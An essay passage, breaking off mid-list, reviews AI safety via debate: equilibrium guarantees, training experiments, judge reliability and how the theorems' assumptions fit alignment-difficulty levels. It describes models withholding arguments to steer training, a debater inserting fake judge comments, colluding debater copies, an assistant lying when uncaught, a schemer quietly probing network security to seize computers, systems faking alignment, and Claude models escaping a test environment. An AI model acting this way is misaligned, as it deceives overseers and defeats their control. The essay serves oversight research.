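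| The error rate stays low during use | A limit on total losses if training continues with the right reward | The continued training works as planned |
| The remaining errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome | Almost nothing | The setting limits the harm from each error |

The first claim is about every policy a network could learn. At a global equilibrium, neither debater could gain much by switching to any of them. At a local equilibrium, small changes no longer help, but a very different policy might. A developer can get evidence of a local equilibrium by checking that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look reasonable.

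The step from local to global has much less support. Buhl and colleagues mention that algorithms can quickly find equilibria in games small enough to list every move in a table, but debates between language models are far too large for that. They also point out that justifying a model's learned intuition might take an enormous tree of arguments, so an honest strategy could exist that ordinary training never finds.

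### Strategies that the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model does. If the model produces the winning honest argument once in a million attempts, a training run with 10,000 attempts has about a 1 per cent chance of ever rewarding it. The scores would still level off, so the run would look to the developer like any other finished run.

This can happen by bad luck, but Buhl et al. worry more that a model might do it on purpose. A model could avoid a behaviour that would earn a high reward in order to keep training from strengthening it. For example, it might hold back a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Buhl et al. call this exploration hacking and consider it the main obstacle between a local and a global equilibrium, but they admit that this view is "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for evidence blank.

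The sketch therefore requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward. Nobody knows how to get one, but the team's ideas include sampling many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much reward is available, and training another model to predict the gains from further exploration. They expect a solution will also need new ways of examining a network's internals.

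One of their suggestions, which is easy to carry out, is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If her score hardly falls, he was probably already close to his best reply, as a Stackelberg equilibrium requires. The test wouldn't expose a Bob who also holds back during the extra training, so it is better at catching unfinished training than deliberate avoidance.

This approach spares a developer from having to define or detect scheming. The developer only has to show that the model misses little of the available reward, and that shortfall can at least be measured. But the reward has to be right, because if it favours falsehoods that the judge can't detect, a model that explores thoroughly will find more of them.

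Li and colleagues' protocol, which came out after the sketch, would simplify the first claim because a program that draws subclaims at random can't withhold anything and doesn't need to reach an equilibrium. The developer would still need an exploration guarantee for Alice.

### When the answers are mostly right

For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with a full examination, in which a judge rules on every branch of every argument, or all 15,625 statements in the running case. No theorem about debate can show that such an examination would find the truth.

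Even a full examination by good judges might fail. A dishonest debater could use "better exam results" to mean higher average marks in one branch of the report and more students passing in another. If each judge sees only one statement at the bottom, nobody notices the switch. Prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination to expose it.

The last two claims restrict the sketch to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage before further training corrects the agent. The researchers assume that the agent makes each remaining error as harmful as it can. They then have to show that sabotaging a piece of research takes more bad actions than the error rate allows.

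The guarantee for prover-estimator debate with ε = 0.05 would be far too weak for an agent that takes 1,000 actions. It ensures only that more than 75 per cent of answers are right, so the agent could average almost 250 bad actions. Lowering that average to ten requires ε = 0.002, and training then has to reach the equilibrium to within 1/64,000 of a point.

Because the guarantee is an average, the errors could also all fall in one run. Continued training would then prevent the damage only if it took effect before that run ended. As a further safeguard, the sketch has a version of the model trained as a checker debate the finished paper several times, and people use the paper only if it passes every time. This helps if the checks fail independently, but copies of one checker may all miss the same flaw.

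If a single action could cause a catastrophe, the fourth claim is false and correcting the agent afterwards would be too late. One idea is to debate many candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out. Buhl's team considers even the argument for low-stakes settings weak with current techniques.

### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

Nobody appears to have trained language models on the exact rules of doubly-efficient debate, prover-estimator debate or Li and colleagues' protocol. Guan and Hou came closest. In their main experiment, both debaters started from the same one-billion-parameter Llama model, and they repeated the experiment with three- and eight-billion-parameter models. The debaters argued over comprehension questions about long passages, and stronger language models ruled on the final claims. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration and the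 prover in every fifth, which follows the advice to let Bob, the estimator, learn faster.

Neither debater learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour stayed close to the original model's. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 per cent even though it had the passage in its prompt. The largest model trained for four days and did no better.

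Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch, arguing that rewards that favour honesty at equilibrium don't necessarily give gradient-based training a usable signal. That may be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The prover hardly changed during training, so it had not begun to learn the game, let alone converged to a bad equilibrium. Guan and Hou also list the small models and shallow debates as likely reasons for the failure.

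Their rules also differed from the protocol. They trained the estimator to match the stronger models' verdicts, whereas in the theorem its payoff is the negative of the prover's. The verdicts gave the estimator labels that a developer wouldn't have on hard questions, which should have made learning easier. The failure is discouraging for anyone who wants to try the protocol with small models, but it doesn't show what would happen with models that can split a claim into sensible parts.

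### A solver and a critic that learn together

Training on simpler forms of debate has gone better. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first case in which training models to win debates made the judge more accurate. The researchers assigned each debater its answer, so the experiment couldn't test whether a model would choose the honest one.

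In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Alice chose her own answers to problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67 per cent of the test problems and didn't change during training. It read Alice's solution and Bob's critique, then voted eight times on whether her final answer was right. The rewards didn't depend on the true answers.

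Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent with debate, compared with 72.6 per cent when Alice trained against the judge without Bob. The same model reached 77.3 per cent when the reward was based on the true answers, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without Bob and training on the true answers. The two-point gain is based on four training runs with Bob and three without. The researchers warn that their statistics overstate the certainty of this gain because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

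The larger difference came after the peak. Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, and her accuracy fell. For example, she inserted comments made to look like the judge's, and by 60 per cent of the way through training almost all of her solutions contained something similar. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak. That stability is valuable when nobody has the true answers, because the developer then can't tell when to stop training.

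The team also tested whether Alice and Bob had stabilised. The win rate can hold steady while both keep changing if their changes cancel out, as in the game with the hidden flaw. So the researchers matched each version of one debater with slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Alice kept improving against a fixed Bob until about 40 per cent of the way through training, and Bob against a fixed Alice until about 25 per cent. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign that they were cycling through strategies.

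This is good evidence that training levelled off, but it doesn't establish the equilibrium that the theorem requires. The comparison covers only strategies that training found. Both roles also learned at the same time, so Bob had no head start, and the team had to cut the learning rate to a quarter of its value to keep this simultaneous training stable. The run with the true answers proves that the network could have learned to solve more problems. The researchers don't know why debate levelled off before reaching that score.

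A single critique is also far simpler than a recursive debate, and the balance between the two roles is fragile. Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar experiment on easier problems, accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) still describes exploitation of the judge as an open problem.

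### Whether Bob needs training too

If an ordinary critic were good enough, developers could keep Bob fixed and train only Alice, which would avoid most of the difficulties with equilibria. The evidence on this is mixed. In preliminary runs by Kenton's team, debate with a fixed critic worked no better than having no critic.

The experiments in *debate with self play best of n optimization*, which selected the best of many attempts instead of training, suggest the opposite. Adding a critic usually made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting the strongest critiques as well made no measurable difference.

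These results may be compatible, because selection can only pick from what a model already writes, while training can teach Alice a trick that works on thousands of problems and that a fixed Bob never learns to answer. The researchers suggest that a stronger critic might matter once Alice has learned to exploit the weaker one. Their main analysis covered only 28 problems, too few to rule out a modest benefit. Until someone settles this with full training runs, a developer who keeps Bob fixed should at least check whether new versions of Alice still lose to him when they are wrong.

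### Critics whose criticism is also graded

Shao and colleagues found a way to discourage spurious objections. They wanted one model to write mathematical proofs and another, the verifier, to find flaws in them. Experts scored a set of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier learned to predict the scores. But it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right score and inventing the flaws. So the experts also scored the quality of the verifier's criticism, and a third model learned to check whether the flaws the verifier named were real.

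The verifier's reward then depended on both its score and its criticism. The third model's average rating of the criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate. Since the verifier trained on these ratings, some of the rise could come from learning what the third model rates highly, without the criticism improving.

The researchers then alternated between training the verifier and training the proof writer, starting each cycle with the verifier, which is the order a Stackelberg equilibrium requires. As the proofs got harder to check, they generated many criticisms of each one and kept those that a majority of further checks confirmed. In the last two cycles, this process replaced the human experts. The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for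 undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

So a proof writer and its critic can improve together over several cycles, at least when the critic is rewarded for being right. In the debate theorems, Bob is rewarded for beating Alice, and Shao and colleagues didn't test whether that would work. Their method also needs experts to score the first examples, which would be the hard part for something as long as the report on teaching methods.

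## How reliable the judge must be

Every theorem in the earlier sections defines the right answer as whatever the procedure, M, would output if the human judge, O, answered all of its questions. If O makes mistakes, the theorems still hold, and the honest debater wins by defending those mistakes. Suppose many trials of the teaching method put every second pupil on the class register into the new lessons, and people mistake this for random assignment. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest Alice writes down what people would say, so she writes "random". Bob can't successfully dispute any line, because a person would rule for her on each one. The debate therefore reaches the same wrong verdict that people would have reached by making every judgement themselves, although it saves them more than 15,000 judgements.

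According to Irving, the safety of debate depends on two conditions. The full computation, in which people rule on every branch, has to be safe even when small parts of it change, and training has to produce something close to that computation. Systematic bias in the people judging can violate the first condition, and successful training doesn't fix this.

How much a judge's mistake matters depends on its cause. Some errors are random, some recur whenever the judge faces a certain question, and some result from what the debaters do.

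### Random errors

The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate covers human answers that vary at random. Each question has a fixed probability of a "yes", and each time it is asked, the answer is an independent draw. The correct output is "yes" if M outputs "yes" with probability above two thirds, and "no" if that probability is below one third. The theorem doesn't cover cases where the probability is between these thresholds.

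The debate goes through M line by line:

1. Alice states the probability that the next line is a "yes". If the line is a human judgement, this is the share of people she expects to say "yes".
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part, and the line becomes a "yes" if the result is no higher than Alice's probability. One honest participant is enough to make this draw fair.
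3. Bob may stop the debate at any line if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then collects r answers to that one question and compares the share of "yes" answers with Alice's number. Bob wins if they differ by at least 1/(4d).
4. If Bob never stops the debate, the last line is the verdict.

Here d is 150K, rounded up, and r is 192d² ln 100. With K = 1, a difference of one sixth of a percentage point decides the dispute, so the judge needs about twenty million answers.

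K comes from a Lipschitz condition, which limits how strongly the output can react to changes in the input. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every other oracle O′ and every question x,

|P[Mᴼ(x) = 1] − P[Mᴼ′(x) = 1]| < K · (the largest change in the probability of a "yes" on any single query).

Without such a limit, Alice could cheat by amounts too small to detect. In a procedure with a million human judgements, she could shift each probability by one in a million. No realistic sample would reveal this at any single line, but there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one line comes out wrong, which changes the verdict if M needs every line to be right.

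To give the honest side its 3/5 chance of winning, the judge needs O(K²) answers, and each honest debater needs O(K²T log T) steps for a procedure of T steps. Alice must also estimate each share very accurately, to within 1/1,200 in the proof when K = 1.

### What random errors do to the report

Suppose people judge all 15,625 statements in the report on teaching methods, with an independent 1 per cent chance of getting each one wrong. They will get about 156 wrong. If all the statements are true and a majority decides, a claim at the lowest level comes out wrong only when people misjudge at least three of its five supports, which happens about once in 100,000 times. One level up, the probability of a wrong result is about one in 10¹⁴.

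If every support has to hold, the same judges almost certainly reject a true report, because the chance that they make no mistake in 15,625 judgements is less than one in 10⁶⁸.

Majorities can fail too, as in the second row of the table, where every true claim has exactly three true supports and every false claim exactly two. The error rate grows from 1 per cent to 2.9, 8 and 19 per cent over the first three levels, and is close to 50 per cent at the top. The last two columns apply the 2023 theorem, with K calculated for people who usually answer correctly.

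| The report | Chance that judging everything gives the wrong verdict | K | Answers needed to settle one disputed judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, all supports true | Practically zero | Just under 2 | 80 million |
| Majority rule, margin of one everywhere | 47 per cent | 729 | 11 trillion |
| All supports must be true, and are | Practically certain | 15,625 | 5 quadrillion |

The definition of K covers every report that M might receive, so a designer who can't rule out thin margins has to use K = 729 for the majority rule. Better constants wouldn't help in this case, because K² alone is 531,441, which is 34 times the number of statements in the report.

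Random error also affects protocols whose proofs assume there is none. Li and colleagues assume that the judge always gives the same answer to the same question. When four of five supports are true at every split, an honest Alice has to win all 293 of their debates. If the judge errs 1 per cent of the time, she has a 95 per cent chance of losing at least one. Asking five people about each final statement and taking the majority lowers this to 0.3 per cent, but raises the human time from 24 hours to 122. That is still less than a tenth of the time needed to judge the whole report.

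This remedy works only if the five people err independently. If 70 per cent of people believe that assigning participants alternately down a register is random assignment, a larger panel is more likely to give the wrong answer.

### Wrong answers in unknown places

When errors are independent, a report with unanimous support can survive a great many of them. Even if people got 40 per cent of the statements wrong, six levels of majority votes would still almost always produce the right verdict. But if the errors fall in the worst places, 729 wrong answers, or 4.7 per cent, are enough to reverse it. (The 156 errors of the earlier example couldn't reverse even one of the five main findings, however unluckily they fell, because that takes 243.)

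Brown-Cohen and colleagues left this kind of error as an open problem in 2023. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a rule for this case. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions those are. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues against her with an extra power:

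1. Bob chooses a classifier, which is a rule that marks some questions as unreliable.
2. The marked questions may make up at most a fraction ε of μ.
3. Whenever the debate needs a person's answer to a marked question, Bob may replace it with any answer he likes.

If Alice's claim is false and depends on human mistakes, Bob can mark and correct those mistakes. He can also abuse the rule by marking and reversing correct answers. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice therefore wins exactly when she has an argument that still holds even if Bob changes any ε fraction of the answers.

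Suppose μ gives equal weight to each of the report's 15,625 statements, all of which are true. Alice is sure to win only if ε is below about half of 4.7 per cent, because the judge's own errors and Bob's false corrections can add up. At 2.3 per cent, the judge may be wrong about 359 statements and Bob may reverse 359 more, for a total of 718, just short of 729 (4.7 per cent of the statements). In a report with no margin, Bob can defeat a true claim by marking just one statement.

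A limit on sensitivity gives some protection of the same kind. If the judge makes 729 errors in the worst places, Alice can't reliably win Li and colleagues' protocol with ρ = 2, whether she defends the true verdict or the false one. The judge's answers no longer support the true verdict, but they support the false one by only three to two. To defend the false verdict reliably, she would need four of five supports to look false at every level, which takes 4,096 errors. Between 729 and 4,096 errors, repeated debates reject both verdicts, which is much better than accepting the false one.

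### Running the rule in practice

A classifier that covers every possible question is far too large to write out. Irving solves this by saving a copy of Bob at the start and using it as the classifier. The judge asks the copy whether it would reject a question, then resets the copy so that it can't adapt its later replies to earlier ones. To enforce the limit, the judge draws random questions from μ and checks how often the copy rejects them. In the debate that follows, Bob may rewrite any answer that the copy rejects.

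The copy has to identify at the outset which human answers it considers unreliable, which could take an enormous amount of computation. Irving considered building up this set gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but several branches may rely on the same question, and he didn't see how to divide the allowance among the branches. If the debaters have limited computing power, the rule may also protect only against sets of errors that they can describe efficiently.

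The choice of μ is harder still. It could be the distribution of questions that people normally answer, or the distribution that trained debaters bring to the judge. People might be right about 99 per cent of ordinary questions but wrong about most of those in a particular debate, because the debaters have steered towards the remaining 1 per cent.

The cryptographer Wei Dai raised a related problem in the discussion of the post. Suppose the oracle can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The questions that bear on this program are such a tiny fraction of all questions about programs that Bob can mark every one that matters and stay within his limit. Alice then can't win unless she can prove her answer without the oracle. The same could happen to the report. If μ covered 100 million everyday questions, an ε of 2.3 per cent would let Bob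 mark 2.3 million of them, easily enough for all 15,625 statements. A distribution taken from the debates avoids this, but it changes whenever the debaters learn something new.

Dai also asked how anyone would set ε when there are no correct answers to compare with. Irving suggested having teams of experts spend more time on a sample of questions to produce better answers. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it a little. This second method would show how much error the tasks can tolerate, but not whether real judges stay below that level.

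### Judges whom the debaters can influence

A fixed oracle always gives the same answer O(u) to a question u, whatever anyone has said before. But a person may answer the same question "yes" after reading Alice's description of a study and "no" after reading Bob's. O(u) then has no single value, and neither does the output of M, which the theorems use as the right answer.

Adding the history of the debate, h, to the question and writing O(u, h) would restore a fixed function, but the correct output would then depend on what the debaters chose to say. A proof that debate agrees with this output would give little assurance, since a manipulative debater could change the output itself.

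Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured an effect of this kind in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had 369 people each judge one debate about who committed the crime in a short detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical technique such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one of six language models, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of an average debater's style. But a debater in training would also select for what works, and might get better at it. In the theorem for random answers with K = 1, a gap of a sixth of a percentage point decides a dispute, which is about a fiftieth of the effect measured here.

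Doubly-efficient debate limits this influence, because raters see only the disputed question. A designer can fix the wording in advance for routine questions, such as whether a study assigned students at random. The designer can't do this when Alice writes the plan and splits the claims herself, because she chooses what the judge has to decide.

An honest debate can also lead people to questions they judge poorly. In the comments on the debate safety case, Dai worried that debaters would drive the judges, or the models that imitate them, away from the kinds of question they can handle. This could happen slowly or suddenly, by accident or on purpose, and as early as the debaters' training. A person who has never considered a type of question may give a confused answer, or may need a long time and a lot of philosophy to give a sensible one. Some unusual inputs might even work on a person as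 a jailbreak works on a language model.

Irving broadly agreed. He hoped for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate's questions differ too much from those on which people are usually right. Developers could also use reliable human judgements to check formal definitions for part of a subject, then use those definitions in place of some later judgements. Dai replied that philosophers have a poor record with such formal solutions, several of which looked good until somebody examined them closely. He also thought people easily accept wrong philosophical arguments and are then hard to talk out of them.

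Irving answered with an analogy to Newtonian physics, which is wrong in general but works well within known limits. Even if an AI system can't convey a better theory to people, debate might still establish that a question lies outside the limits of their current theory. The system would then decline to answer. As Irving acknowledged, this is acceptable only if people can do without the answer, and in a contest with other AI systems they may need it. Dai's objection seems strongest for questions about values or decision theory, where even the limits are in dispute, and weaker for more familiar questions, such as whether a study assigned its students at random.

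### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

The 2018 proposal rests on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. For a refutation to succeed, the honest debater has to find a flaw and the judge has to recognise it as one.

The theorems prove most of the first requirement. Doubly-efficient debate requires by definition that the honest side can win with limited computing power against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In prover-estimator debate and in Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob doesn't even have to know where the lie is.

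No theorem replaces the second requirement. Each of these debates can end with a person answering a question, and the proofs assume that the answer is right, or at least right on average. If people find a false statement at the bottom of the report more convincing than its correction, Bob can lead the debate to that statement and still lose.

The premise matters more when the judge listens to whole arguments, as in the original proposal and in most experiments. Bob then has to undo the effect of what Alice has already said, which he couldn't do if one of her messages stopped the judge from listening to any reply. Assuming that no message could do this to a person is a substantial claim about human psychology, which is outside the scope of complexity theory.

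### What to measure about the judge

An assessor should test judges on the questions that trained debaters bring to them, including debaters trained to win with false answers. A general test of reading or reasoning covers the wrong distribution of questions. Experts with much more time can supply reference answers for a random sample. If the judge agrees with them on all 129 questions in a sample, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 2.3 per cent, the level at which the unanimous report was still safe under Irving's rule. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 questions without an error. The judge needs 25 hours to answer that many, but the reference answers could take many times more work. Since the experts may share the judge's misconceptions, the sample should also include cases with known answers, such as invented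 studies whose flaws the assessor planted.

Whether more raters would help depends on how many errors they share, as well as on how often each is wrong. If two people are each wrong on 1 per cent of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one question in 10,000. If both are instead wrong on one in 200, they share half of their errors, and a larger panel won't remove those. The assessor should also note what the shared errors have in common, because errors concentrated in one type of statement are dangerous if a whole branch of the argument depends on that type.

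To measure the debaters' influence, the assessor can ask separate groups of people the same question, worded neutrally for one group, by Alice for another and by Bob for a third. The fixed-oracle theorems assume that the answers don't depend on the wording. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of research problems, proposes similar experiments on how small perturbations affect an oversight protocol run with people. It also asks whether raters do better with more time, discussion or help from weaker AI systems, and whether they ignore such help or follow it blindly. The assessor should therefore test judges under the conditions they will work in.

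A model that imitates the judge needs its own test. Buhl and colleagues require one limit on how far people's judgements depart from reality and another on how far the model's judgements depart from people's. These errors can add up. If people are wrong on 1 per cent of the report's statements and the model disagrees with them on another 1 per cent, the model could be wrong on 2 per cent, or 312 statements.

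These measurements go out of date as the debaters learn. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge model never changed, but a debater trained without an opponent learned to fool it. Testing the judge only before training would miss this, so assessors have to repeat the test on fresh debates throughout training.

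## Which levels of alignment difficulty the assumptions fit

Testing judges and debaters throughout training may not show how the system will behave once people rely on it. That behavior depends partly on how hard it is to align advanced AI, which nobody knows. Two published scales describe the possible levels of difficulty, and the assumptions behind the debate theorems are far more plausible at some levels than at others.

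### Two scales of difficulty

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios:

- In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient. They include training on human ratings and Constitutional AI, in which an AI system does much of the rating according to written principles.
- In the intermediate scenario, advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but enough focused research can prevent it.
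- In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so developers must not build one.

Anthropic lists debate under scalable oversight, the methods that let people supervise work they couldn't check unaided, but doesn't assign it to any of the three scenarios. It says scalable oversight may be the most promising way to train systems that exceed human abilities. It expects its research to make the most difference in the intermediate scenario. In the easier versions of that scenario, it hopes to make a lot of progress by improving methods like Constitutional AI. In the harder ones, it considers interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, the approach most likely to work.

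*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the same range more finely, into ten levels. Each level is defined by a technique that would be sufficient to align AI powerful enough to transform society. The sequel, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), keeps the levels and describes the typical failures at each.

| Level | What would be enough | Typical failure |
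|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training with sensible goals | People misuse the system or give it a reckless goal |
| 2–3 | Careful human feedback, with AI feedback added at level 3 | The system learns a crude version of the intended goal |
| 4–5 | Scalable oversight, with help from AI researchers at level 5 | The system seeks reward and lies when nobody can catch it in time |
| 6 | The same, plus tools that look inside the system | The system has a long-term goal of its own and behaves well while it waits |
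| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems | The system also resists training that would change its goal |
| 8–9 | A theory worked out in advance, or a replacement for deep learning | Abilities jump suddenly, and methods that worked on weaker systems fail |
| 10 | Nothing | Alignment is impossible in principle |

Martin puts scalable oversight at level 4 and names debate at level 5. At both levels, good enough feedback on a system's behaviour can train deception away, but from level 6 onwards even perfect feedback can't. Martin suspects a big jump in difficulty at that point. The order is tentative, and Martin allows that interpretability may turn out to be easier to develop than scalable oversight.

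Anthropic still publishes its 2023 text, but its researchers' views have since diverged. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) thinks alignment could still be as hard as the Apollo programme and is only somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP. Both comparisons come from a graph by Chris Olah, also of Anthropic, that inspired Martin's scale. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) is more optimistic about alignment than ever, but agrees that nobody has solved it for systems whose work people can't understand.

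### Placing the assumptions

Neither Anthropic nor Martin goes through the debate theorems' assumptions one by one, so the placements below are inferences from their descriptions, except for most of the last row, which follows directly from how Martin defines the levels.

| Assumption | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | Levels 6–7 | Levels 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A procedure defines the right answer | Plausible for many tasks | Plausible for many tasks | Plausible for fewer of the tasks that matter | Doubtful |
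| The debaters are matched, and training finds the honest strategies | Plausible | Plausible but unproven | Doubtful, since the model may hold back or resist | Implausible |
| The arguments are stable | Depends on the question | Depends on the question | Often false for the claims that matter most | Often false for the claims that matter most |
| The judge rarely errs | Plausible on familiar questions | Uncertain, since debaters learn to exploit mistakes | Uncertain, and a model of the judge may deceive too | Implausible |
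| Honesty in training carries over to use | Plausible | Plausible while debates continue | Not on the strength of the reward alone | Implausible |

The assumptions that a procedure exists and that an argument is stable seem to concern the question rather than the AI system, but they still get less plausible further up the scale because the questions change. According to the 2024 sequel, people who think alignment is hard also tend to think that an aligned system would have to do harder things to protect the world from unaligned ones. Automating cyber defence might be enough in an easy world, but a hard one might require self-replicating nanotechnology. A procedure for checking a security patch is much easier to write down than one for checking the nanotechnology. At level 6 and above, people also need to know that a system did nothing harmful among thousands of actions, and a single harmful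 action would make that claim false.

The second row changes at level 6 because the theorems assume that each debater tries to win. If both debaters are copies of one model with its own long-term goal, they share that goal and may advance it more by cooperating than by trying to win. Opposed rewards prevent this cooperation only if the debaters pursue those rewards.

The assumption in the judge's row has a similar problem, because training needs a model that imitates human judges. UK AISI considers the possibility that this model deliberately misrepresents human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained. It proposes using a judge model too weak to scheme, but leaves open whether such a model could judge well enough.

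### Where ordinary feedback works

At levels 1 to 3, a developer who can see a failure can usually fix it. The 2024 sequel gives the example of an AI system built to do research by itself. Its objective left out limits on computing resources, so the system tried to get around them. The system did not try to hide this, the developers noticed, and a better objective or a restriction would have fixed the problem.

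By 2026, AI systems could do some of this repair work. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked alone on ten categories of failure, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. It improved the benchmark scores in all ten without making the models less capable. Each failure already had a benchmark, so these were the easy case for ordinary feedback.

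Debate theorems add little at these levels, because the remaining risks are misuse and badly chosen goals, and debate addresses neither. If a company trains a system to raise its share price by any means, a sound debate can establish whether a plan would raise the share price, but not that the goal was a bad one.

Leike also argues that developers may never need such theorems for the most capable systems. On this view, people only have to build an AI that is about as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to take it over. Alignment researchers can understand its work because it is in their own field. The AI can then work out how to align its successors.

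A commenter on Leike's post replied that copies of one model make the same mistakes. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. A research project also involves small judgements throughout, such as what to plot or which result looks interesting, so nobody can check them separately. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) rejects the idea that current alignment is good enough to hand the problem over. It argues that progress will take many rounds of experiments and that people can't wait, because companies will use AI for riskier work in the meantime.

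The commenter's objection applies equally to a debate between two copies of one model.

### Where people can't check good work

The theorems best fit levels 4 and 5. According to the 2024 sequel, the most likely of the harder failures is a system that seeks short-term reward and behaves well whenever bad behaviour would reduce that reward. The theorems assume almost exactly this kind of debater.

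In the sequel's example, an assistant called Helper answers accurately whenever its overseers can check the answer. A user then asks whether a new economic policy will raise the budget deficit. Human experts can't determine the answer, and the overseers would rather hear "no". The true answer is "yes", but Helper says "no" because the lie will be discovered only after it has received the reward.

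In a debate, a second copy of Helper would earn a reward for exposing the lie, so Helper would have a reason to say "yes". That works if the case for "yes" rests on enough separate evidence to survive a few errors, and if the judge's preference for "no" doesn't decide the outcome. An economic forecast that depends on one disputed estimate would fail the first condition.

A Helper trained this way stays honest only as long as it expects a debate to follow. But if it weighs expected reward, a debate doesn't have to follow every answer. Suppose a random tenth of its answers go through enough debates to expose a lie 99 per cent of the time, and the penalty for a caught lie is ten times the gain from a successful one. Lying then lowers its expected reward. The developer does have to keep feeding these results back into training, or the penalty has no effect.

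It is less clear how far real systems have reached these levels. In November 2025, Hubinger thought developers had not yet met the hard version of this problem, because people could still understand what models were doing by reading the transcripts. That has started to change. In autumn 2026, AI agents wrote millions of lines of proof, too many for anyone to review, although a proof checker can check them. Leike reports little progress on hard tasks with no clear test of success, even though the team focused its oversight research on them for much of 2025. Leike's best guess is that the tasks for which the team had reliable answers don't benefit from reasoning. Debate would have the same difficulty with those tasks, because it can only help with questions that argument helps to settle.

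### When a system is only waiting

At level 6, a system may perform well in training for reasons other than honesty. The sequel describes an AI system called Planner that writes excellent factory schedules. Planner also uses a little of its computing power to study the factory's network security, because it wants to take over more computers, but it won't act until it is certain to succeed. It wouldn't lie about the budget deficit, because the lie would eventually be discovered and it would lose people's trust. A debate about its schedules would correctly find them excellent. The reward would be correct every time and would reinforce Planner exactly as much as an honest system, so the developer couldn't tell from correct rewards which of the two they had trained.

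UK AISI's safety case sketch proposes training a system by debate and continuing to train it while it is in use. As long as the stakes are low, this plan doesn't require proof that the system has the right aims.

Paul Christiano defines low stakes by multiplying the most harm a single decision can do by the number of decisions the system makes before the next round of training. Stakes are low if the product is small compared with everything the system could affect. Suppose an AI agent writes 40 reports on teaching methods between updates, and a false report can waste at most one term at one school. The agent can then waste at most 40 terms before training starts to correct it.

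To keep the stakes low for research inside an AI company, UK AISI would run two copies of the system. One discusses ideas with staff but can't run code, and the other runs code only in the sealed datacentre described in the safety case sketch. Neither takes questions about values, where people may be more systematically biased.

This is a strong reply to the worry about Planner because it needs no assumption about motives and already allows for the most harmful errors. Planner is waiting for one decisive opportunity, and a low-stakes setting by definition has none.

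The argument could therefore reach level 6 on Martin's scale, but probably no further. At level 7, a system interferes with its own training, for example by making deliberate mistakes elsewhere so that training corrects those instead. UK AISI sets this possibility aside by assuming that the system is not extremely superhuman. Even at level 6, the exploration guarantee would probably depend on tools that look inside the model, as Martin's scale also implies.

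The setting also has to be as sealed as the argument assumes. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to be contained, but according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so this was not normal use.

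The sealed system's work can also cause harm outside the datacentre. If staff rely on one of its papers to decide whether a more powerful model is safe to release, that one decision could do enormous harm, which the calculation for the agent's own actions doesn't cover. UK AISI acknowledges that the most dangerous systems probably won't operate at low stakes. It hopes that a proven limit on errors would in practice be good evidence of an aligned system, and that people make fewer mistakes where mistakes would be most serious. The theorems don't support either hope, because they limit only the average error rate.

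### The case that the hard part lies outside the reward

Hubinger separates the problem of supervising a system smarter than its overseers from the problem of what it learns from that supervision. At the start of 2024, Hubinger gave three ways in which the second could go catastrophically wrong. The likeliest, at 20 to 25 per cent, was training on long tasks in the real world. Hubinger still considers it the most concerning of the three, and describes it in four steps:

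1. Companies train AI systems on tasks such as running a business for months, because that is worth a lot of money. Gaining resources and influence helps with nearly all such tasks.
2. Enough of this training produces a system that consistently pursues long-term goals.
3. Most systems of that kind would pretend to be aligned, so that training leaves their goals alone until they are in use.
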